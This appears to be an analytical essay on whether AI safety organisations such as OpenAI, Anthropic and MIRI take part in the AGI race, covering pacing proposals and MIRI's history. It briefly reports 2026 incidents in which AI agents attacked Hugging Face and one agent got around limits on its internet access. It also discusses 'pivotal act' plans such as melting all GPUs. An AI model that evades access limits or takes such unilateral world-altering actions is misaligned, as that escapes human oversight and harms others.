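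Many of the replies came from people who didn't recognise themselves in either camp. One was annoyed that Tegmark seemed not to understand commenters who thought people should try for global coordination but also invest in safety in case the world rushes ahead, and that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Another suggested a "camp D" for people who think nobody can stop the race or control the result. This commenter had wanted to build AI "before someone evil" did, but gave that up after realising how hard alignment was. They still worked on alignment, hoping to keep Camp A from killing everyone, but also supported Camp B as far as it had a chance.

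A defender of the division said the main issue was whether racing under present conditions is desirable, so Camp B included both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until it was safe. This answers some of the complaints, but it doesn't account for someone who wants everybody to stop yet thinks a responsible developer stopping alone would make matters worse.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by a researcher who is pessimistic about alignment, replaces the camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to get countries to agree to stop the race, so that people can build an aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make things go well even if the race continues. The author thinks that the plans are compatible and that far more money goes into Plan 2, so extra money may do more good in Plan 1, even for donors who have more hope in Plan 2. A commenter objected that the plans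 conflict directly, because people who aren't trying to stop the race will want whoever cares most about alignment to get ahead. That seems true of people who back a particular lab, but it doesn't apply to an institute that publishes everything and favours no lab.

The charge of taking part seems easiest to support where money is involved. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces much of AI safety to two networks, one around Yudkowsky and LessWrong and the other around Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. A writer on the EA Forum, reposting Tegmark's question, concluded with dismay that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence was in Camp A. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said the movement had been wrong to support the leading AGI companies, because this had led to race dynamics, although interviewees disagreed about the movement's main mistakes.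 If these critics are right, the people who supported those companies meet the effect test much more clearly than a group of mathematicians does.

Even the mathematicians might affect the race in a way unrelated to their mathematics. A lab could point to their institute as proof that clever people are dealing with the dangers, even if nobody at the lab had read its papers. A commenter under Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement was about this kind of "cover". Some people think alignment research is worth doing even though it might make racing look respectable, while others think this problem is so severe that researchers should work on stopping the race instead. Another commenter claimed that most people who say they do alignment research and oppose racing are insincere and support racing in practice, but gave no evidence beyond personal impressions.

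The institute could give a lab cover, meaning a reason to keep going, without proving anything useful. The staff can do a good deal about this, unlike the technical effect of a theorem. If all five mathematicians publicly asked the lab to stop, it would have difficulty citing them as a reason to continue.

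## Do companies that build AI for the sake of safety count as racing?

The imaginary institute's five mathematicians never train a frontier model, but other people with the same worries decided that they had to train one. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founders, some of whom had helped train OpenAI's GPT-3, later started a second company for much the same reason.

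Both companies are racing by the conduct test, because they train some of the most capable models in the world. They defend this by arguing that the race is safer with them in it.

### The case for a careful builder

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other people will build AGI whether or not careful people do.
2. Research on how to make it safe requires the most capable models.
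3. A successful company that takes precautions can get its rivals to take them too.
4. People who care about safety should therefore build AI at or near the front.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases the first premise on "scaling laws", the finding that AI improves predictably with more computing power. The company wrote that it might prefer progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for the future it expected. Several of its founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, so they were partly predicting the results of their own work. The prediction could still be right, because other researchers might have made the same discovery a little later.

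But even if AGI is coming anyway, its date can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. If a year is worth that much, a company that brings those models a year closer does a lot of harm. Amodei would presumably answer that early years were worth less. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of the models then available was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is reasonable, but the hurry of those years also created large companies whose investors and rivals now make it hard for them to slow down.

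Anthropic gave several reasons for the second premise. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself using a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

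These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they don't show that the researchers must own them. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the labs have so far let evaluators in but held back some access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's further reason was that it wanted an organisation that knows how to put new safety research into real systems quickly, and an organisation without real systems can't do that.

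The research also doesn't require being first. In 2023, Anthropic worried that the most careful researchers would end up "far behind the frontier", but a lab a few months behind would avoid that. Anthropic seems to have accepted this at the time. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in November 2022.

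### The race to the top

The third premise is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

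The hiring story partly answers an objection by the researcher Andy Matuschak. In his notes on *Core views*, he complained that Anthropic had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. He also wanted to know how the company, its funders and its staff would resist their enormous incentives to accelerate, which the hiring story doesn't explain.

A clearer case of one lab copying another came in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators and OpenAI soon promised the same. But OpenAI had its own reasons to invite scrutiny, because its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer.

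Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it leads other labs to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company in second place.

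An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a careless lab would build AGI with a 50% chance of disaster. A careful lab then enters, with a 40% chance of getting there first and a 20% chance of disaster if it does. If its entry has no effect on the careless lab, the overall chance of disaster falls to 38%. If the careless lab copies some of its precautions and cuts its own risk to 40%, the overall chance falls to 32%. But if the careless lab hurries and its risk rises to 80%, the overall chance rises to 56%, and the careful lab would have done better to stay out. In this example, entering lowers the overall risk only if the careless lab's risk stays below 70%.

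Defenders of these companies say that abstaining would hand the lead to someone less careful, as in the comparison between 50% and 38%. Critics say that each new lab gives the others a reason to hurry. Both effects can be real, and nobody has measured either. That comparison also assumes that the careful lab really is more careful.

Amodei often has China in mind when he talks about less careful developers. He writes that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But if Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would probably have led instead. So competition with China is a much stronger reason for some American company to stay ahead than for founding another one.

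### Stepping aside and standing apart

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company later described the promise as assisting others "instead of racing with them".

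The idea is good in principle. A lab cuts corners because it would rather win than let its rival win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this reason disappears if the lab values a careful rival's success as highly as its own. OpenAI's Charter comes close to this attitude, since it counts the company's mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build safe AGI.

In practice, OpenAI can easily avoid keeping the promise. It decides which projects are value-aligned, and a company that considers itself the most careful will have trouble finding another that qualifies. The other project also has to get close before OpenAI does, which is hard to establish when the top labs keep changing places. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, since its new statement of principles left the promise out, though the Charter still contained it in June. Earlier in April, Altman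 had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". His remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring, which is different from handing it to the most trustworthy rival.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid a different part of the race, the contest to release a better chatbot every few months. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, started the company with two others in 2024. They hoped that having nothing to sell except a superintelligence would protect them from short-term commercial pressure. But they also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so they were still trying to reach superintelligence quickly. A company that releases nothing also gives its rivals fewer precautions to copy.

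### Who slowed down in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's speed now openly depends on its rivals, so it meets the response test for being in a race. Anthropic could reply that stopping protects nobody when a company has no lead, but every lab except the leader can make the same excuse.

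Anthropic did hold back when it was ahead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is very critical of the company, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow it deliberately. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the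 attack on Hugging Face.

The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

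Some labs slowed down before any such tools existed. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported for Time in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It released GPT-6 Astra early the next month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting soon afterwards where Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

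Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Straits Times, the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This let it move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable.

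These episodes show that a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do so for long, or merely because the technology is moving too fast. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, points out that OpenAI's September pause directly followed a series of security breaches. One agent had got around limits on its internet access to reach a public chatbot. Pausing to fix such a problem is more like a brief interruption than a decision to develop AI more slowly.

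Anthropic, by contrast, said that no incident caused its delay. But as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, where it told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, because a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

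Both companies kept selling new models, and each released one in November. Anthropic's took the lead on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI, which may have lost first place because of its pause. But Anthropic might have overtaken it anyway, and two releases are too few to tell.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The delay was also only six weeks, about as long as the typical leading model has stayed in the lead. The pressure that the letter's signatories described might be much stronger if a company delayed for a year.

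### Is fourteen days enough?

Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model to help build a more capable one, though it can use the model for safety and security research in the meantime. The wait is meant to address the danger that AI will soon speed up its own development. METR, which began assessing the company that autumn, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and security work and which counts as building more capable models.

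In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought that Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be closer. He was almost speechless at how short the wait is, and he thinks the driver needs to stop the car.

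Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Anthropic's voluntary rule of waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days each time, which would add 12 to 18 months. That is roughly the extra time he said could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own estimate the law might be enough, but the voluntary rule would fall far short. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

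The difference between 14 days and 90 is a fair measure of how much Anthropic thinks it can do alone. A lab that waits three months might lose its place if its rivals don't wait, but not if they all do.

### What "pacing" keeps from the race

"Pacing" is also a running term. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz credits some of the open letter's success to its use of this word instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". People could sign without agreeing that anyone should slow down yet. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

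Much of the race image therefore still applies. The labs are still moving in the same direction, towards a prize they want. Amodei hopes that coordination would give them time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. But he gives up the ideas that only speed matters and that whoever slows down must lose.

Motor racing has a similar arrangement. After a crash, a safety car comes onto the track, and the drivers follow it slowly without overtaking until the track is clear and the race resumes. But the drivers obey because race officials can penalise them, and AI has no such officials yet.

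Altman and Amodei disagree about who should have that authority. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which compares the two plans, OpenAI wants the labs to agree on the limits among themselves but doesn't say who would check. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to check models and be able to block their training or release. OpenAI has its own reason to want a common standard, because a lab that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are slowing down too.

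OpenAI also dropped another part of the race image. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company favored a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether control was about to be lost, which weakens the commitment.

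The replies to Amodei's September essay only partly matched the companies' positions in the race. Pacing lets everyone keep their places, so one might expect the leaders to like it more than those behind. Altman, whose company was at the front, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety, as ETV Bharat reported. But Musk, whose company xAI was also behind, supported Amodei.

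Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold back Chinese AI.

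Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. Amodei's answer would be useful because only the first of his reasons involves a rival. If he would oppose even that pause, Anthropic is building AI mainly because it wants the result, and the race explains only how fast it is building.

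## Was MIRI ever in the race?

OpenAI and Anthropic began with people who thought someone careful had to build advanced AI. MIRI's founders had planned to build it years earlier but never got close, and MIRI now campaigns for everyone to stop. Whether MIRI was ever in the race depends partly on the period, because it has changed its strategy several times.

### From a fast AI to a friendly one

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical document on how to design a self-improving AI that would stay benevolent. As he looked into the problem, he came to think he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality, and MIRI turned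 to alignment around 2003.

In 2000, then, MIRI was in a great hurry but had little reason to mind who got there first. If every superintelligence would be moral, a rival's would do as well as its own. Once Yudkowsky believed that an AI would be good only if its designers knew how to make it good, a careless rival's success became a disaster. Worrying about safety gave MIRI a reason to race that it hadn't had before. (The change may have been more gradual than this. A timeline that Wei Dai had an AI compile gives the founding mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving AI", so the founders may have suspected from the start that friendliness would take some work.)

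By 2011 Yudkowsky was explaining MIRI's plan in a video, which a reader of Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* later found. He reasoned that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and that "'Someone' is us."

MIRI planned to build a superintelligence, but from about 2006 to 2012 its staff spent most of their time trying to establish communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking. They taught courses in rationality and ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

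### "Just go do it"

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would now do only research, most of it mathematics (MIRI, 2013). It described building a "stably self-improving AI with humane values" as "one promising approach" to the dangers of AI.

MIRI worked on a problem called the "Löbian obstacle". A theorem in logic shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove that its own proofs can be trusted, so an AI that acts only on proofs will have trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way. MIRI published this work, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, commented on one draft within hours of its posting on MIRI's blog. The research was also cheap, with small workshops costing about $5,000 each.

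MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) describes Friendly AI research as often turning philosophical problems into mathematical ones, and then into engineering problems, but leaves open who would do the engineering.

That October, MIRI discussed its strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky told them that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it."

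Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AGI project at the last moment and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. But he said this didn't have to happen in "MIRI's basement". Any project with a reasonable level of concern could do it, though he thought all existing projects fell far short of that level.

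MIRI wanted a particular kind of builder to succeed, and it was gathering people who might join such a builder. So it was not quite like the imaginary institute discussed earlier, whose five mathematicians publish proofs for anyone to use.

The comparison with an architect fits MIRI better than it fits that institute. Yudkowsky estimated that specifying how the AI should arrive at its values would be about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would be getting the rest of the AI right, so that those values survived as it improved itself. Anyone who finished the whole job would have designed most of an AGI.

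MIRI also expected its own route to be slow. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, told the visitors that the fastest way to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, which would look very different from a system designed for safety. If he was right, MIRI could build AGI first only if nobody else was close to building it.

Amodei was unconvinced by parts of this. He doubted that using learned components nobody fully understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. He also suggested that many AIs that could end the world might first make mistakes about how it works, and fail before they threatened anyone. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe, but that this isn't enough. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which trains the kind of systems they were arguing about.

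MIRI seems to have made its formal aim of building AI more conditional that year. According to Dai's AI-written timeline, its mission changed from creating a Friendly AI to making sure that smarter-than-human AI went well, and it would build such an AI itself only if necessary. In its April announcement, MIRI used the new description but said the mission "remains the same".

### One decisive act

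MIRI's original idea was an AI that would act for all of humanity. Yudkowsky called its goal "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. People at MIRI later called such a system a "sovereign", because it would decide for itself what to do with the world.

They came to prefer a "task" AI, a more limited system that would carry out specific jobs. The most important job would be a "pivotal act", one big enough to change the whole situation, for example by preventing others from building a dangerous superintelligence. They discussed melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI. They also discussed copying human minds onto computers, where the minds could think fast enough to solve the rest of the problem.

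It isn't clear when the plan changed. One reader of Dai's post remembered a deliberate switch around 2016 but wasn't confident of the date. According to an AI search that Dai posted, Yudkowsky's first article on task AI dates to June 2015. MIRI's own documents only narrow the change down to a five-year period. In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said CEV was "kind of already off to the side" because it was too difficult for the time being. In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) explained in a footnote to *2018 Update* that MIRI hoped to learn how to align AI systems for "limited tasks", which would not be enough for a "full CEV-class autonomous AGI".

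The plan to use a task AI was still a plan for a race, even though a task AI sounds more modest than a sovereign. The project performing a pivotal act has to do it before anyone else builds a dangerous superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson argued that one country could win the AI race permanently only by disabling the other. Melting every GPU would disable everyone, at least until they made more GPUs.

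The plan did not require MIRI itself to perform the act. MIRI (2017) described itself as a research nonprofit in its appeal for donations. According to Dai's timeline, the appeal also set out a strategy in which a suitable project would build a "minimal aligned AGI" to end the period of greatest danger.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI started a new programme that involved more engineering. Soares, by then MIRI's director, wrote that one goal was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". These would be an alternative to gradient descent, which labs use to train modern AI by making many small adjustments. MIRI wanted foundations that people could understand and align from the start, and its researchers wrote software to test their ideas.

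In 2018 MIRI stopped sharing most of this research. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a "decision to default to nondisclosure on new results", and Soares wrote that the technical details would stay private for the time being. According to Dai's timeline, MIRI did this partly because it worried that the results might also help people make AI more capable. MIRI had been cautious before. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that it had "tried paranoidly" to check that one piece of mathematics "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, even though the mathematics involved no practical engineering.

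A competitor would keep its research secret, but so would a safety group that didn't want to help the competitors, so it matters who was supposed to use the results. Soares hoped that MIRI would clear up enough confusion to "port the understanding to those who will need it" before anyone built AGI. He also wrote that the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and a lab planning to beat DeepMind to AGI would have wanted more capable software.

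But Soares also wrote that "haste is essential", partly because many of his colleagues were alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. MIRI was hurrying because of the labs' progress, though its published aim was to help whoever built AGI.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said that the project had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. He also said they had been moving too slowly. The field was working to a deadline, so he thought it was better to drop slow projects for ones that offered a real chance of the first AGI being built on foundations people could align. He still didn't say who would build that AGI.

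MIRI had expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. An employee, commenting on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

### Asking everyone to stop

In 2023 MIRI changed direction again. It now thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had been more willing to listen to warnings than MIRI had expected. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop development later.

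MIRI kept some technical research but gave it a lower priority, and one staff member publicly disagreed. In December, MIRI (2024) reported that it was carrying out the new strategy and setting up new teams.

MIRI still says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think that people at their present level of ability should try to align one. They would rather find ways to make people smarter first and let those people work on alignment.

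Dai had suggested something similar in 2004, when he told MIRI that it might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes, such as enhancing human intelligence.

### Dai's case against the old plan

In November 2025 Dai went back to the old argument. He expected defenders of MIRI to say that nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy. He answered that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for five reasons that people could have seen at the time.

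1. MIRI was relying on its own theory of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Philosophers disagree about this, and MIRI would have been building one side's answer into a machine that could change the world.
2. A small team could not expect to find every hidden safety problem. If it was cautious it would never press the "launch" button, which made the plan pointless. If it would have pressed the button anyway, the plan was reckless.
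3. If everything worked, a small group would at some point have held enough power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. It was predictable that the plan would draw other groups into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It also left people who wanted a pause struggling to get attention and money.

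The second reason seems the strongest. One reader replied that a team could try to solve the problem, check its solution three or four times, and not build the AI if it failed. Dai answered that cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, only for the system to turn out to be insecure years later because the proof relied on a false assumption. This happened even though the whole field was free to look for mistakes and eager to find them. A small team working quickly and in secret would have far less protection against its own errors. Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas weren't closer to working, because otherwise MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

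Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side, though he said about a quarter of his comment was devil's advocacy. As he understood it, the case for building a Friendly AI was that it was a very bad plan and every other plan was worse. Listing the plan's faults doesn't answer that argument. He thought Dai's first four problems would arise no matter who built a superintelligence, including a large international project, and that somebody would build one eventually.

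Byrnes also doubted Dai's preferred alternative. Most of today's geniuses don't work on making AI safe, and he thinks they have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. A world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. Dai's plan therefore depends on delaying AI until the new geniuses are ready, and the two disagree about how feasible that is.

### Planning an act and recommending one

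Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, didn't recognise the plan Dai described. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. In his experience, they were trying to solve alignment, create a public field that could help, and get the people who would make the big decisions to think more clearly.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, brought up task AI and pivotal acts. She wrote that, at the very least, MIRI had been telling others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over the world. When she once suggested at MIRI that an AI could make billions of dollars, she was told that it had to be "much bigger than that". Her colleagues also expected the first AGI to be so far ahead that even a deliberately limited and inefficient one could outdo everything else, which would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

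Habryka replied that there is a huge difference between trying to take over the world and saying that someone should carry out such an act if they are going to build a very powerful AI anyway, which he says himself all the time. He objected that Dai was presenting it as common knowledge that MIRI was trying to take over the world. Dai had originally written that the plan was for a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after talking to Habryka and Taylor.

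Taylor and Habryka disagreed less than it seemed. Taylor claimed only that MIRI's intentions were ambiguous and that its secrecy made them harder to judge, not that it definitely meant to perform the act itself. Habryka accepted that he knew much less about the years of confidential research, when building an AI might have been a bigger part of the strategy.

Dai and Habryka were also partly talking about different years. Dai's debate with Yudkowsky was mostly over by the time Habryka got to know MIRI. For the earlier period, the documents support Dai. Besides the video and "just go do it", Taylor found a MIRI article saying that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. After rereading the old discussions, Habryka was more convinced that people had seriously argued for going ahead and building it, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky had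 never sounded very confident it would work.

Habryka's distinction matters for deciding who is racing. Someone who only recommends a pivotal act isn't building anything, but telling the leading lab that it could save the world by getting to AGI first still gives the lab a reason to hurry, even if the advice is to go ahead only when the AI is safe.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Dai gives the evidence for his fifth reason in a footnote. Citing an article, he writes that Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who invested in it. Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction but couldn't find them.

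If this is right, MIRI's co-founder helped start one of the leading labs, but that isn't evidence that MIRI's *plan* drew anyone into the race. Byrnes separates Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI from his efforts to tell people how important superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other, and giving talks and introducing people to investors belong with the second. The talk in 2000 wasn't a warning about AI, because he wasn't yet worried about it.

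Byrnes, the reader mentioned earlier, guessed that Demis Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail. Nobody in the thread offered evidence against this. DeepMind also took a very different technical approach, so it was hardly copying MIRI's research.

Dai's footnote doesn't mention OpenAI, but there is some evidence of a link. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, though he may have said it partly to needle one of his company's fiercest critics. There was also an indirect link through DeepMind, because OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before they started.

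Nobody knows how much later these labs would have appeared without Yudkowsky. Thiel might have met Hassabis some other way, or DeepMind might have found another investor. Byrnes thinks there is at least a reasonable case that raising awareness brought AGI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment, and he has mixed feelings about the result. The possibility that it brought AGI closer is awkward for Dai, because drawing attention to the danger was part of what he told MIRI to do in 2004.

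Dai also claims that MIRI's plan made it hard for people to call for a pause, but this claim has less support. Another reader found it plausible and asked for examples, but Dai doesn't seem to have given any.

### Where the answer changes

The four tests of whether a group is in the race give different answers for MIRI, and some of the answers change over time.

| Period | Aim: to be first? | Conduct: building AGI? | Effect: helped a builder? | Response: hurried by rivals? |
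|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | In a hurry, with little reason to mind who won | Designs on paper | Interested Legg in AGI | No clear sign |
| 2003–2012 | Yes, itself or a similar group | Mostly communities and events | Introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel | No clear sign |
| 2013–2016 | Yes, but perhaps through another project | Published mathematics | No known help from the mathematics | No clear sign |
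| 2017–2020 | Wanted the first AGI to be alignable, whoever built it | Private software experiments | Probably little, as it kept most results private | Hurried by AI progress |
| 2023 onwards | No, wants everyone to halt | No | Not through technical results | Tries to stop the labs |

If aims are what matter, Dai is right to count MIRI as a former participant in the race. By that standard, MIRI entered around 2003, when it started to care who finished first, and left gradually. From 2013 it was more open to somebody else building the AI, in 2020 it gave up its main attempt to find new foundations, and by 2023 it wanted nobody to build the AI.

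Judged by what it did, MIRI was never in the race, because it never trained a frontier system. Its effect on the builders is clearest around 2010, when it was mostly running events, and came through an introduction that Yudkowsky's contacts made possible. An organisation that had never wanted to build anything could have made the same introduction.

The years from 2017 to 2020 are the hardest to classify. If the new foundations had worked, MIRI would have had to build an AI on them itself, give them to a lab, or keep them secret while other people went ahead. Soares wrote about passing on what MIRI had learned, but in 2013 Yudkowsky had said he had little hope of rescuing somebody else's project that way. Because the research failed, MIRI never had to choose.

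## Does safety research speed up the builders?

MIRI's clearest effect on the builders came from an introduction to an investor, which had nothing to do with its research. Other safety work has reached the labs more directly. A lab can adopt a method safety researchers developed, use their findings about models to design better ones, or measure its progress with a test they wrote. It can also gain from the attention, recruits and respectability the field brings. People in AI safety disagree about how much this has hastened AGI.

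### Learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped turn language models into useful assistants. People choose the better answer from each pair a model produces. A second model learns to predict their choices. The lab then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to know how people could supervise an AI whose actions they could not easily judge. One idea was to have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He thought nobody could make much progress on such ideas until the simplest version of learning from human judgements worked.

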